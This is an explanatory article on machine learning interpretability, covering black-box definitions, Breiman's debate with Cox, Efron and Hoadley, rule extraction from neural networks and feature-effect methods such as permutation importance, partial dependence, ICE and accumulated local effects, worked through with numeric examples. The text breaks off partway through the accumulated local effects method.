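# Whether machine learning models are black boxes, and what explanation methods have changed

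## What people mean by a black box

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can record but whose inner workings they cannot follow. In machine learning, the term usually refers to models that a computer has fitted to data. The standard example is a neural network, which passes numbers through many layers of simple calculations. Other examples are random forests and boosted trees, which combine many decision trees (flowcharts of yes–no questions) into one prediction. Such models often predict well, but nobody can tell from their internal numbers how a given input affects the result. This is a problem when a bank, a hospital or a court acts on the prediction, or when a researcher hopes to learn from the model how something works.

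Some researchers build models simple enough for a person to follow, usually called "interpretable" models. Others keep the complicated model and, after training, compute a description of its behaviour, called a post-hoc explanation. One popular kind, attribution, gives each input a number for its share of one prediction. Researchers disagree about whether a model is still a black box once it has been explained this way, partly because people use the phrase "black box" for quite different conditions.

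### Learners, models and errors

Most of the argument concerns supervised learning, in which a training procedure, called a learner, takes examples that each pair some inputs with a known output and produces a model, a function that turns new inputs into a prediction. Each input variable is a feature, such as age, income or yesterday's wind speed. People use "random forest" for both the learner and the model, which hides the fact that a person can understand one without the other. The procedure for training a random forest fits on a page, but the resulting model may be too long to fit in a book.

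Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, recalled a 1970s project to predict ozone levels in the Los Angeles Basin. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted predictions 12 hours ahead, early enough for a useful health warning. The features were more than 450 weather measurements, and the output was the next day's ozone level. Breiman's team fitted large linear regressions to the first five years of records, the training set, and set aside the last two years as a test set. The final model raised too many false alarms, and the project failed.

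Training error is a model's error on the examples it learned from, and test error is its error on examples held back from training. A flexible model can get its training error close to zero by memorising the examples, including their noise, so a low training error is weak evidence that the model will do well on new cases. Test error is a better guide if the new cases resemble the test set. When researchers compare the accuracy of two models, they normally mean accuracy on a test set.

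### Why a coefficient is easy to read

A linear model predicts with a weighted sum:

f = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

In a linear model, raising x₁ by one unit while holding every other feature fixed changes the prediction by b₁, whatever values the features had at the start. The single number b₁ therefore describes all that x₁ does in the model. *GLM, GAM and more*, a textbook chapter on extensions of the linear model, explains that this works because the features' effects add up without influencing each other and each effect follows a straight line. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, call such coefficients the ideal form of an interpretable feature effect.

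Even here, coefficients need careful reading. As a description of data, a coefficient is the difference in the *average* outcome associated with one more unit of a feature when the other features are held constant. The lecture notes *Interpreting Regressors* show why that last condition matters, using a regression that predicts how good hurdlers are from their height and weight. If the coefficient for height is positive, then among hurdlers *of the same weight*, the taller and therefore thinner ones are better on average. But tall people tend to weigh more, so the average tall hurdler could still be worse than the average short one. Coefficients in different units, such as per mile and per volt, also have no common scale, so the larger one does not necessarily belong to the more important feature.

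A coefficient can no longer be read on its own when one feature changes the effect of another, which statisticians call an interaction. In a regression for daily bike rentals, *GLM, GAM and more* lets the effect of temperature differ between workdays and days off. One more degree adds 74.5 predicted rentals on a day off but 40.1 on a workday, presumably because commuters ride in any weather. The printed output lists 74.5 for temperature and −34.4 for the interaction, so a careless reader could conclude that warmer weather reduces rentals on workdays. Curves cause a similar problem. If a model contains both x and x², raising x by one unit generally changes x² too, so neither coefficient has a meaning of its own.

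### A model with no single slope

A formula with two features is enough to show the difficulty, and anyone can check its behaviour by hand:

f = 3 + 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 4. Each averages 2, and because they are independent, their product averages 2 × 2 = 4. The mean prediction is 3 + 4 + 2 + 4 = 13.

What does x₁ do in this model? The coefficient printed next to it is 2, but the product term also contains x₁. Raising x₁ by one unit changes the prediction by 2 + x₂:

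| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 2 | x₂ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction at x₁ = 1 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| Prediction at x₁ = 2 | 7 | 13 | 19 |
| Change for one more unit of x₁ | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The coefficient 2 is therefore the slope only where x₂ is zero, at the edge of the data. It also depends on where x₂ is measured from. If we measure x₂ from its midpoint, writing z for x₂ − 2, the same function becomes 5 + 4x₁ + z + x₁z. The coefficient of x₁ changes from 2 to 4, although every prediction stays the same.

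An approximation can also fit f well overall and still be wrong about individual cases. The best approximation to f without a product term, −1 + 4x₁ + 3x₂, accounts for about 95 percent of the variation in f. An analyst who looked only at the fit would accept it and report a slope of 4 for x₁. That is the correct average, but the slope can be as low as 2 or as high as 6 in individual cases.

### Secret, too complex, or simply the world

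Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" for a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend or that its owner keeps secret. Some models are both. Rudin considers COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again, secret but not too complicated. It uses more than 130 factors, but its documentation indicates that people could understand the model if the company published it. A large neural network can be too complicated even when anyone can download its code and weights, because inspecting them does little to help people understand it.

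Secrecy and complexity need different remedies. Disclosure would reveal how COMPAS works but would not explain the network. Researchers can run a public network on any input and observe the output, while the owner of a secret formula may refuse them even that. Explanation methods that query a model therefore address complexity, but they need the owner's consent if the model is secret. Secrecy can also encourage complexity. A short formula is easy to reverse-engineer, so, as Rudin points out, a company that sells a secret one has a reason to make it complicated.

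Opacity also depends on the observer. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites Burrell's list of sources of opacity, which includes technical illiteracy alongside complexity and secrecy. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, go further and treat opacity as a continuous scale, on which a model's place depends on what the observer already knows. This is persuasive for middling cases, such as a decision tree with fifty leaves, which may be clear to a statistician but not to a defendant. The observer's knowledge matters less for a network with billions of weights, which an expert can follow little better than a layperson.

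Breiman describes a different box, which contains nature and produces the data. Features go in one side, the outcome comes out the other, and the analyst never sees the mechanism between them, which statisticians now call the data-generating process. An analyst can assume a formula for this mechanism, such as a linear regression, or treat it as unknown and look for any function that predicts the outcome well. Breiman's argument about two cultures of statistics is about this choice. Either way, the analyst ends up with a model, and conclusions drawn from it are, in Breiman's words, "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". Replacing a neural network with a linear regression therefore gives the analyst a model that people can read, but does not reveal the mechanism that produced the data.

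### What it would take to follow a model

"Interpretable", the opposite of "black box", is also ambiguous. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that papers regularly called their models interpretable without defining the word, and that its meaning varied between papers. Lipton distinguishes transparency, which covers ways of understanding how a model works, from explanations produced after the fact.

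*Simulatability* concerns the whole model and means that a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. "Reasonable" is subjective, but the limits of human patience and memory narrow what it can mean. Rudin cites the old finding from psychology that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. If a decision tree has 20 questions on the way to each answer, a person could trace one prediction in a minute but never take in the whole tree, which may have more than a million endpoints.

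*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation in a model should have an intuitive meaning of its own. A decision tree node that tests whether a patient's blood pressure exceeds 150 meets this standard, but a weight on an anonymous or heavily processed feature does not, however simple the model's formula. Lipton warns that even intuitive weights are fragile. In a model of flu risk, the coefficient for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the features include signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity, which affect both who gets the vaccine and who falls ill.

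*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning algorithm. For linear models, mathematicians know the shape of the error that training minimises. They can prove that training arrives at a unique solution, unless one feature is an exact combination of others, in which case infinitely many sets of coefficients fit equally well. Deep learning offers no comparable guarantee. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) treats this as a separate problem, "learning opacity", and notes that a network's designers may not understand how it learns even though they have full access to the process.

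The formula f = 3 + 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ is simulatable, since a person can easily compute any of its predictions by hand. Yet no single number gives the effect of x₁, because that effect depends on x₂. A model can therefore be easy to follow even if one coefficient can't sum up a feature's effect. These two properties are easy to confuse because linear regression has both.

These distinctions undermine the common belief that linear models are transparent and neural networks are not. Lipton argues that a linear model with enough features, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact network. For example, a regression on the 450 ozone features needs 450 multiplications for one prediction, while a network with five inputs and a single layer of four units has 29 adjustable numbers. Linear models keep their advantage in algorithmic transparency. But the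 later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* adds that matching a deep network's accuracy often makes them less transparent in another way, because it requires features that experts have engineered so heavily that the inputs no longer mean much to anyone.

Post-hoc explanations, such as a caption, a heat map over an image or a list of similar past cases, can be informative even while the model's mechanism stays hidden. Lipton compares them to the reasons people give for their own decisions, although no one can inspect the brain's calculations. These explanations are attractive because the model keeps all its predictive power. But they can be plausible and wrong, especially when their makers have tuned them to please readers.

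Lipton's terms are still used, though not always as he defined them, and none has a standard test. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured simulatability by asking people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability by asking how the formula behaves as one variable moves through an interval. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts readable models by the same three terms, but uses algorithmic transparency to mean that a model's path from input to output can be inspected, whereas Lipton applied the term to the learning algorithm.

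### Three questions to keep apart

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of a set of photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier trained on them may learn to label everything orange a basketball, and it will score well on held-out photographs from the same set. A general explanation of the model is that it labels orange objects as basketballs, while an explanation of a single prediction is that the object in that photograph was orange. Both are true of the model, but in the world being orange does not make an object a basketball.

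An explanation that points to the colour is faithful because it correctly describes what the model does, even though the model has not learned what a basketball is. An explanation that pointed to the ball's shape and seams would sound far more sensible but would misdescribe the model. Faithfulness and truth about the world therefore need separate tests, and agreement with expert opinion does not show that an explanation is faithful.

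The general question and the question about one case also have different answers. Scholbeck and colleagues call these questions "global" and "local". In the formula with two features, the slope of x₁ is 4 on average, but it is 5 for a case with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3. The prediction for that case is 26, which is 13 above the mean. Explaining why it is so high requires deciding how to treat the product term, which contributes 12 of the 26 and belongs to neither feature alone.

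An interpretation of a model may not hold for the process that generated the data, especially when the model is poor or the sample unrepresentative, according to *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, part of the documentation for the widely used software library scikit-learn. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* reports a related view from the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who holds that scientific understanding is limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent, rather than by complexity itself. A simple regression can have this problem as badly as a deep network. One way to check an interpretation is to use simulated data, because the researcher has written the data-generating process and can compare the model's slopes with the true ones.

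## The argument that accurate models cannot be read

Computer scientists expected learned models to be hard to read long before they could train good ones. In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that the teacher of a learning machine would often know little about what happened inside it, as Bau (2024) recounts in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*. According to Héder, a researcher at the Hungarian institute SZTAKI, the neural network pioneer Frank Rosenblatt used the term "black box" in 1957, but only for a single artificial neuron. By the 1990s people were applying it to whole networks. Baron (1994) wrote in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* that one of the main drawbacks of these networks is that they appear as black boxes and cannot explain how they get from an input to an output.

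### Reading the hidden units

People who inspected the numbers inside a network could sometimes interpret them. A typical network has "hidden" units between its inputs and its output, each of which computes a weighted sum and squashes it with an S-shaped curve. Baron describes a network that Rumelhart and colleagues trained on two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship, it had to name the relative. By inspecting the weights, the researchers found that one hidden unit distinguished the English family from the Italian one, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Another team trained a network to choose the opening bid in bridge and found hidden units that in effect counted the cards in each suit, and one that tracked the hand's high-card points.

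These readings took a lot of investigation, and the methods that worked for bridge did not help with sonar or medicine. Researchers therefore looked for a general method that would turn any network into if–then rules. Gallant's medical system, also in Baron's survey, did this for one decision at a time. It listed the inputs that had pushed a unit towards its answer, largest weight first, and stopped once the remaining inputs could no longer reverse the answer. Suppose the supporting inputs had weights of 5 and 3, and the others had weights of 2 and 1. The first input would not be enough, because the rest add up to 6. The first two add up to 8, which outweighs the remaining 3, so the rule would have two conditions. Doctors judged the rules reasonable. But Gallant had built the network so that its units stood for symptoms, diseases and treatments, and most networks have no such labels.

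### Turning networks into rules

By 1995 there were enough of these methods for Andrews, Diederich and Tickle to review them in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*. Some methods translate a network into rules unit by unit, while others use only the relationship between its inputs and outputs. *Understanding the data*, an online guide to the subject, lists this difference along with several measures of quality, including the rules' accuracy, their comprehensibility and their fidelity, meaning how well they match the network's answers, right or wrong.

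Rules that were both short and faithful proved hard to extract. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* deals with networks in which no single hidden unit has a clear meaning. The method starts from one input and the network's answer to it, then gradually widens the range allowed for each feature. At every step, it tries to prove mathematically that no input within those ranges would get a different answer. Each finished rule is therefore guaranteed to be true of the network.

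Thrun tested this on a small network, with five hidden units, that modelled a robot arm bolted to a table. The rules had to separate safe joint positions from those that would drive the arm into the table. Some rules were short and general. One set limits on only two of the five joints and covered 17.1 percent of all positions. Near the boundary between safe and unsafe, however, the rules became increasingly narrow. The first 100 covered 47.8 percent of positions, the first 1,000 covered 61.6 percent, and the first 10,000 covered 84.4 percent. Thrun doubted that compact and accurate rules would ever exist for arbitrary networks, and concluded that "neural networks are their own best description".

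Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, gave up the guarantee in exchange for something a person could read. Their algorithm, TREPAN, grew a decision tree that imitated the network. An ordinary tree-growing program keeps splitting its training examples into smaller groups, so it chooses the questions near the bottom of the tree from very few cases. TREPAN avoided this by generating new cases and using the network to label them, so that it had at least 1,000 cases to consider before choosing each question. It expanded the tree wherever that could most increase agreement with the network, and it stopped at 15 questions. A question could take the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?", so one question could cover several conditions.

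The table compares the network, a tree that the standard program C4.5 grew directly from the data, and TREPAN's tree. All figures are percentages of test cases.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | TREPAN tree accuracy | TREPAN's agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
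| Congressional votes | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, and smaller. On the protein task they averaged 10 questions, compared with 155 for C4.5's. In the heart data, the network beat C4.5's tree by 13.5 percentage points, but TREPAN's tree recovered 10.8 of them, so most of the gap must have come from the way C4.5 learned its tree and not from a limit on what a tree can express. On the protein task TREPAN recovered less than a third of the gap, so what a tree can express does sometimes limit its accuracy.

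A TREPAN tree is less satisfactory as an explanation of the network. The tree and the network agree on 94.1 percent of the 303 heart patients, so for the other 18 or so, the tree explains a decision that the network did not make. TREPAN also draws each feature's value separately when it generates cases, so it may test the network on patients who could not exist.

Benítez, Castro and Requena (1997), in *Are artificial neural networks black boxes?*, translated the network exactly instead of approximating it. They proved that a common type of network is equivalent to a set of fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be true to any degree between 0 and 1, and announced that networks "will no longer be seen as black boxes". Each hidden unit becomes a rule with one condition per input. Neither "and" nor "or" combines the conditions correctly, so Benítez and colleagues defined a new operator, which turns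 degrees a and b into

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

Two conditions that are each true to degree 0.9 combine to about 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.5. The translation is exact but no shorter than the network. A network with 20 inputs and 40 hidden units becomes 40 rules with 20 conditions each, joined by an operator that few people find intuitive. Five years later, van der Zwaag, Spaanenburg and Slump (2002), in *Analysis of neural networks in terms of domain functions*, still reported that people saw networks as a mysterious "black box".

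### Why flexibility seems to rule out reading

The reasoning behind the complaint begins with how flexible learners store what they have learned. A network with one layer of k hidden units computes

f = c + v₁s(u₁) + v₂s(u₂) + … + vₖs(uₖ)

where s is the S-shaped curve and each uⱼ is a weighted sum of all the inputs. If wⱼ₁ is the weight that carries x₁ into unit j, the slope of the prediction with respect to x₁ is

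v₁w₁₁s′(u₁) + v₂w₂₁s′(u₂) + … + vₖwₖ₁s′(uₖ)

where s′ is the steepness of the curve. With 40 hidden units, the effect of x₁ is a sum of 40 terms. A large positive term may cancel a large negative one for some inputs and not for others, because every uⱼ depends on all the features. A random forest spreads an effect out in another way: the same feature may appear in thousands of questions across a hundred trees.

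A single parameter therefore usually has no meaning of its own, unlike b₁ in a linear model. The weight w₁₁ might be large even though x₁ hardly affects the prediction, or small even though x₁ affects it a great deal. Some units in the family-tree network did have a meaning, but nothing in training forces units to have one.

The next step in the argument is that accuracy comes from this same flexibility. A rigid formula makes errors that more data cannot fix. For example, the best additive approximation to f = 3 + 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ misses about 5 percent of the variation, however large the dataset. A flexible learner can find the missing interaction without anyone specifying it. If accuracy needs flexibility, and flexibility spreads each effect over parameters that mean nothing, then an accurate model cannot be readable.

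The steps support only a weaker conclusion. The formula with the product term describes its own data perfectly and still fits on one line, so a model can gain some flexibility and remain readable. How much flexibility a problem needs depends on the data. The argument also depends on the assumption that people learn from a model by reading its parameters, which Breiman attacked.

### Breiman's grades

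Breiman co-invented a leading method for growing decision trees and rated the trees A+ for interpretability. He once used a large tree to study delays in the Colorado criminal courts, and showed it to a group of the state's judges. One question in the tree separated out a district with unusually long delays. Afterward, Breiman heard one judge tell another that he had always known the people in that district were dragging their feet. The judges needed no training in statistics to follow the tree, but the remark also suggests that people readily accept a model that agrees with them.

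Breiman gave single trees only a B for prediction. He gave random forests, his own preferred method, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. To build a forest, the algorithm grows perhaps 100 trees, each on a slightly different version of the training data, and chooses each question in a tree from a random handful of features. The forest's prediction is the trees' combined vote, which nobody can follow even though each tree is easy to follow by itself.

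Breiman compared the two on ten data sets. These six show the range:

| Data set | Forest, test error (%) | Single tree, test error (%) | Share of the tree's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 3.4 | 12.4 | 73% |
| Handwritten digits | 6.2 | 17.1 | 64% |
| Breast cancer | 2.9 | 5.9 | 51% |
| Soybean disease | 5.7 | 8.6 | 34% |
| Glass | 22.0 | 30.4 | 28% |
| Diabetes | 24.2 | 25.3 | 4% |

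On the 5,000 test letters, the tree makes 620 mistakes and the forest 170. On the diabetes data, which has 768 cases, the difference amounts to about eight people, so a hospital would lose little accuracy by choosing the single tree. A post office that used a single tree to read envelopes would misread nearly three times as many digits as with a forest. Breiman drew a general rule from results like these, the "Occam dilemma", that simple and readable functions do not make the most accurate predictors. The table supports only the claim that forests beat single trees, by a margin that ranges from trivial to huge, because it contains no other readable model. Rudin later argued that the conflict between accuracy and readability often disappears on well-prepared tabular data.

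### Accurate information from a forest

Breiman advised finding the most accurate model first and then working out why it predicts so well, although people often cite the Occam dilemma as his conclusion. His biostatistician friends told him that doctors could interpret logistic regression, a relative of linear regression that predicts probabilities, and would choose it over a more accurate forest for that reason. Breiman thought this was the wrong choice to offer them, writing that "The goal is not interpretability, but accurate information." Readability is one way for a model to provide information, but that information may be wrong if the model predicts badly.

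Breiman's main example was a set of records on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. The records had 19 variables, which he refers to only by number. He estimated each model's error by holding back a random tenth of the patients, and did this 100 times.

| Method | Variables used | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Predict that everyone survives | none | 20.6 |
| Logistic regression | all 19 | 17.4 |
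| Logistic regression | 7 and 11 | 22.9 |
| Logistic regression | 12 | 15.7 |
| Logistic regression | 17 | 19.3 |
| Random forest | all 19 | 12.3 |
| Random forest | 12 alone, or 17 alone | 14.3 |

An analyst would normally judge the variables in the logistic regression by dividing each coefficient by its standard error. Variables 7 and 11 scored highest on that measure, but when Breiman ran the regression on those two alone, it did worse than predicting that every patient would live.

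To measure each variable's importance in the forest, Breiman scrambled its values and recorded how much the error rose. Variables 12 and 17 stood out. Either of them alone gave a forest with an error of 14.3 percent, and using both was no better, because the two are highly correlated and carry much the same information. Breiman suspected that this correlation had misled the regression, so he removed each of the two in turn and fitted it again, but little changed. He also applied the scrambling test to the regression, and neither variable made its top three. The regression had not extracted enough information from the data to be a good guide to which variables mattered, and this was visible in its test error but not in its coefficients.

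This is good evidence that a readable model can mislead, but weaker evidence for the forest. The gap between 17.4 and 12.3 percent is about eight patients. Breiman also used the same records to find variables 12 and 17 and then to check them, so their error rates look somewhat better than they would on new patients.

One row of the table complicates the Occam dilemma. A logistic regression on variable 12 alone had a lower error than the regression on all 19 variables. The forest was still more accurate, but it had also helped identify a readable model that was more accurate than the one the doctors would have used. Neither model shows whether variable 12 helps cause death, since a symptom of severe illness would predict death just as well.

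### The Rashomon effect

For many data sets, a large number of different models have about the same error, close to the minimum. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Akira Kurosawa film in which four witnesses agree on the facts of a crime but tell very different stories about it.

Suppose an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best linear regression that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have errors within 1 percent of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three illustrative equations. Only one variable, x₈, appears in more than one of them. Its coefficient is −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another, so an analyst who found only the equation with −0.6 would report that x₈ barely matters.

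Flexible models can also fit the same data in different ways with about equal accuracy. When Breiman removed a random 2 or 3 percent of the training data, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small network 100 times on simple data with three features, changing only the random starting weights. The runs produced 32 distinct solutions, each giving a different picture of the data, with about equal test error.

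A coefficient in a linear regression depends on which *other* features the equation contains, as in the regression for hurdlers, and the Rashomon effect means that the data often do not determine which those should be. Any one of the 140,000 regressions therefore gives only one possible account of what its features do. This weakens the usual defence of linear regression, that its coefficients show what each feature does. The margin of error printed next to a coefficient does not help, because it assumes that the analyst has already chosen the right equation.

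Breiman thought the same thing had happened in an earlier study of the hepatitis data. Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron had drawn 500 random resamples of the patients and selected the important variables again in each. None of the four variables in the original analysis was selected in more than 60 percent of the resamples, and they concluded that nobody should take the original list too seriously. Breiman's explanation was that variables 12 and 17 can substitute for each other, so a model that includes one leaves out the other.

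One remedy for the Rashomon effect is to average many competing models, which makes the result more stable and often more accurate. Breiman cites a study of toxic chemicals in which averaged logistic regressions beat the best single one. But the analyst gives up the simple equation, because an average of many small regressions is no easier to read than a random forest.

### Cox, Efron and Hoadley reply

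The journal printed Breiman's article with comments from four statisticians. David Cox, whose model for survival times is among the most widely used in medicine, disagreed most sharply. He accepted that a black box might be the better choice for short-term economic forecasts or flood warnings, where future conditions resemble past ones. But statisticians often have to predict what will happen under different conditions. Cox's examples were the future course of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease, in the United Kingdom, and the effect on cancer rates of cutting the medical use of X-rays by a tenth. A low test error is weak evidence that a model can answer such questions, because the test cases come from the old conditions. For example, a random forest that predicts a quantity averages outcomes from its training data, so it can never predict a value higher than the highest in that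 data. Cox also suspected that poor data and badly designed studies limit most conclusions more than the choice of model does.

In the rejoinder, Breiman conceded the point about changed conditions. He agreed that a simple model drawing on scientific knowledge is a reasonable choice when data are scarce and someone has to decide. But he did not accept that statisticians should *always* start from such a model. Geneticists were bringing them data with thousands of variables, and astronomers had records of two billion objects.

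Efron wrote that the article looked, at both first and second glance, like an argument for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle". He objected that prediction is rarely enough. The post office may be content with any method that reads addresses correctly, but the doctor who collected the hepatitis data also wanted to understand the disease. Efron also warned that new methods tend to look better than old ones because their inventors put more effort into tuning them. In the hepatitis data, variable 12 or 17 had appeared in 60 percent of the resamples, but variable 19 had appeared in 59 percent. Efron therefore thought it was not obvious that the forest had found the variables that mattered, and he asked in what sense any of them was "important".

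Breiman admitted that the question of variable importance had puzzled him on and off for quite a while, and that importance had no satisfactory theoretical definition. He still made the more modest claim that the more accurately a model predicts, the more faith one can have in the variables it depends on. He and Efron also meant different things by "knobs". Efron meant the numbers inside the fitted model, which sometimes outnumber the data points. Breiman answered that a random forest has only one setting to adjust, which is true of the learning algorithm but doesn't make the fitted model any easier to read.

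Breiman also compared complex models to modern physics. General relativity is much harder to understand than Newton's laws, but physicists accept it because it is more accurate, and try to extract usable information from it. The comparison is limited because each symbol in the equations of general relativity stands for something physical, while a threshold in the 83rd tree of a forest does not.

Bruce Hoadley, of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, challenged the Occam dilemma with a counterexample from business. The company's scorecards add up points for each fact about a borrower, and clients, lawyers and regulators had to be able to understand them. Hoadley had built one with 27 characteristics that slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. People could follow how the card reached a score, but they could not treat the individual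 points as findings about borrowers, because only one of the 162 point values was statistically significant. Hoadley's other objection applied the Rashomon effect to the forest. He doubted that anyone could measure importance in a black box, because he expected that for any model that relied on a given variable, someone could build an equally accurate one without it.

Breiman called the scorecards an exception, and said that readability was a secondary goal that analysts could finesse. He described a computer scientist at a money management firm who picked stocks with large neural networks. Asked how he explained the networks to clients, the man said he fitted trees to their inputs and outputs and showed people the trees, adding, "Keeps them happy!" TREPAN does essentially the same thing, and Craven and Shavlik had already tried it on a financial network. In *Understanding Time-Series Networks*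 they extracted a tree from a network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark, and the tree predicted as well as the network. When that happens, the firm could use the tree instead. If the tree predicts less well, the firm is showing clients a different model from the one it uses to manage their money.

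## Varying an input and watching the prediction

TREPAN explained a network by building a simpler model to imitate it. An analyst can also keep the original model, change one of its inputs and see how the predictions change. This requires running the model but not knowing its parameters, so it works on a linear regression, a random forest or a neural network. Permutation importance, the oldest such method in common use, gives each feature a single number. Partial dependence, individual conditional expectation and accumulated local effects produce curves.

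### Shuffling a column

Permutation importance is the general form of Breiman's scrambling test on the hepatitis data. The analyst shuffles one column of the table, so that each case gets its value from another case at random, and runs the model again without retraining it:

importance of xⱼ = average error with xⱼ shuffled − average error with xⱼ intact

Shuffling a column keeps its values but breaks their connection with the outcome and the other features. A random forest doesn't need a separate test set to measure how this affects its predictions. Each tree learns from a random sample that leaves out about a third of the cases (Wright, Burk and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*), and Breiman tested each tree on the cases left out of its sample.

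Suppose the model f = 3 + 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ predicts its outcome perfectly, with x₁ and x₂ independent and spread evenly from 0 to 4. Shuffling x₁ raises the average squared error from 0 to 46.2, and shuffling x₂ raises it to 27.6, so the model depends more on x₁. Neither number shows whether a higher x₁ means a higher or a lower prediction. Adding the two numbers would count about 3.6 points of error twice, because shuffling either feature disrupts the product term.

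Permutation importance depends on whether the analyst uses training or test data. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) trained boosted trees on 20 features of pure noise. The trees fitted accidental patterns in the features and used them to predict. On test data, every feature had an importance of about zero because none improved the predictions. Permutation importance on test data therefore measures whether a feature makes the model more accurate, so it can be near zero for a feature the model relies on heavily.

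### Fixing one feature and averaging over the rest

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, proposed partial dependence as a way to see the direction and shape of an effect. To find the height of the curve at x₁ = 1, the analyst writes 1 into the x₁ column of every row, leaves the other columns alone, runs the model on all the rows and averages the predictions. Repeating this for other values of x₁ gives the whole curve:

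PD(x) = average over all cases i of f(x, other features of case i)

In the running example, x₂ averages 2, so the partial dependence on x₁ is 3 + 2x₁ + 2 + 2x₁ = 5 + 4x₁, a straight line with slope 4.

The curve can bend. Friedman trained boosted trees to predict income from 9,409 questionnaires that shopping-mall customers had filled out in the San Francisco Bay Area. The curve for age climbed to a peak at 45–54 and then fell.

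Friedman showed that partial dependence fully describes the form of a feature's effect if that effect is added to the effects of the other features or multiplied by them. For example, the running model can be rewritten as 1 + (1 + x₁)(2 + x₂), so the effect of x₁ is always a straight line, but its slope depends on x₂. In more complicated interactions even the shape may vary, and Friedman recommended the average as a summary only when the shape does not vary too much.

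### One line for each case

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, plotted the individual lines instead of averaging them. They called the result an individual conditional expectation, or ICE, plot. Each line takes one case, holds its other features at their real values and varies the feature of interest:

ICEᵢ(x) = f(x, other features of case i)

For a case with x₂ = 0, the running model gives the line 3 + 2x₁. For a case with x₂ = 4, it gives 7 + 6x₁. Across all the cases, the slopes range from 2 to 6, whereas the lines would be parallel if x₁ did not interact with any other input. The average of the lines is the partial dependence line, 5 + 4x₁, and an analyst who saw only that average could not detect the interaction.

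The average can also hide an effect. Goldstein and colleagues simulated data in which x₂ raised the outcome by 5 per unit when a third feature was positive and lowered it by 5 when that feature was negative. They fitted boosted trees, and the partial dependence of x₂ was nearly flat, as if x₂ did not matter. The ICE plot showed one group of lines going up and another going down.

The same thing happened with real data from a depression trial in which 156 patients received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The model's average predicted depression score was the same for both treatments, but switching an individual patient from therapy to the drug changed the predicted score by between −3 and +3 points, a range that matters clinically. Goldstein and colleagues coloured the lines by marital status and found that the model generally predicted better results from therapy for married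 patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

A flexible model can find interactions in noise, so they also tested whether this interaction could be an accident. They generated 19 artificial data sets in which the treatment did not interact with anything, trained the same kind of model on each, and hid the real plot among the 19 resulting plots. The real plot was easy to pick out, which would happen by luck only one time in 20. In a similar test on wine ratings, the real plot was easy to confuse with another. Both tests check whether an interaction exists in the data, but checking whether the size of a curve matches a known effect requires a different kind of test.

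### When two features move together

Partial dependence combines each value of x₁ with every value of x₂ in the data. This is harmless if the features are independent. Now suppose that x₂ always equals x₁, while the model stays the same. Partial dependence is still 5 + 4x₁, because x₂ still averages 2. But at x₁ = 0 the average includes predictions for cases such as x₁ = 0, x₂ = 4, which never occur. The curve is therefore at 5 there, although the model predicts 3 for every real case with x₁ = 0.

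One fix is to average the predictions for real cases only, first those with x₁ near 1, then those with x₁ near 2, and so on. When x₂ equals x₁, the prediction for a real case is 3 + 3x₁ + x₁², so this curve has a slope of 3 + 2x₁. Friedman considered this method and rejected it because the curve for x₁ then includes the effect of x₂ as well, so it could slope upwards even if the model ignored x₁.

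Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed a method that stays near the real cases without mixing the two effects. Accumulated local effects, or ALE, works as follows:

1. Divide the range of x₁ into intervals, usually with about the same number of cases in each.
2. For each case in an interval, run the model twice, once with x₁ at the upper edge of the interval and once with x₁ at the lower edge. Keep the case's other features as they are, and subtract the second prediction from the first.
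3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, and shift the finished curve so that its mean is zero.

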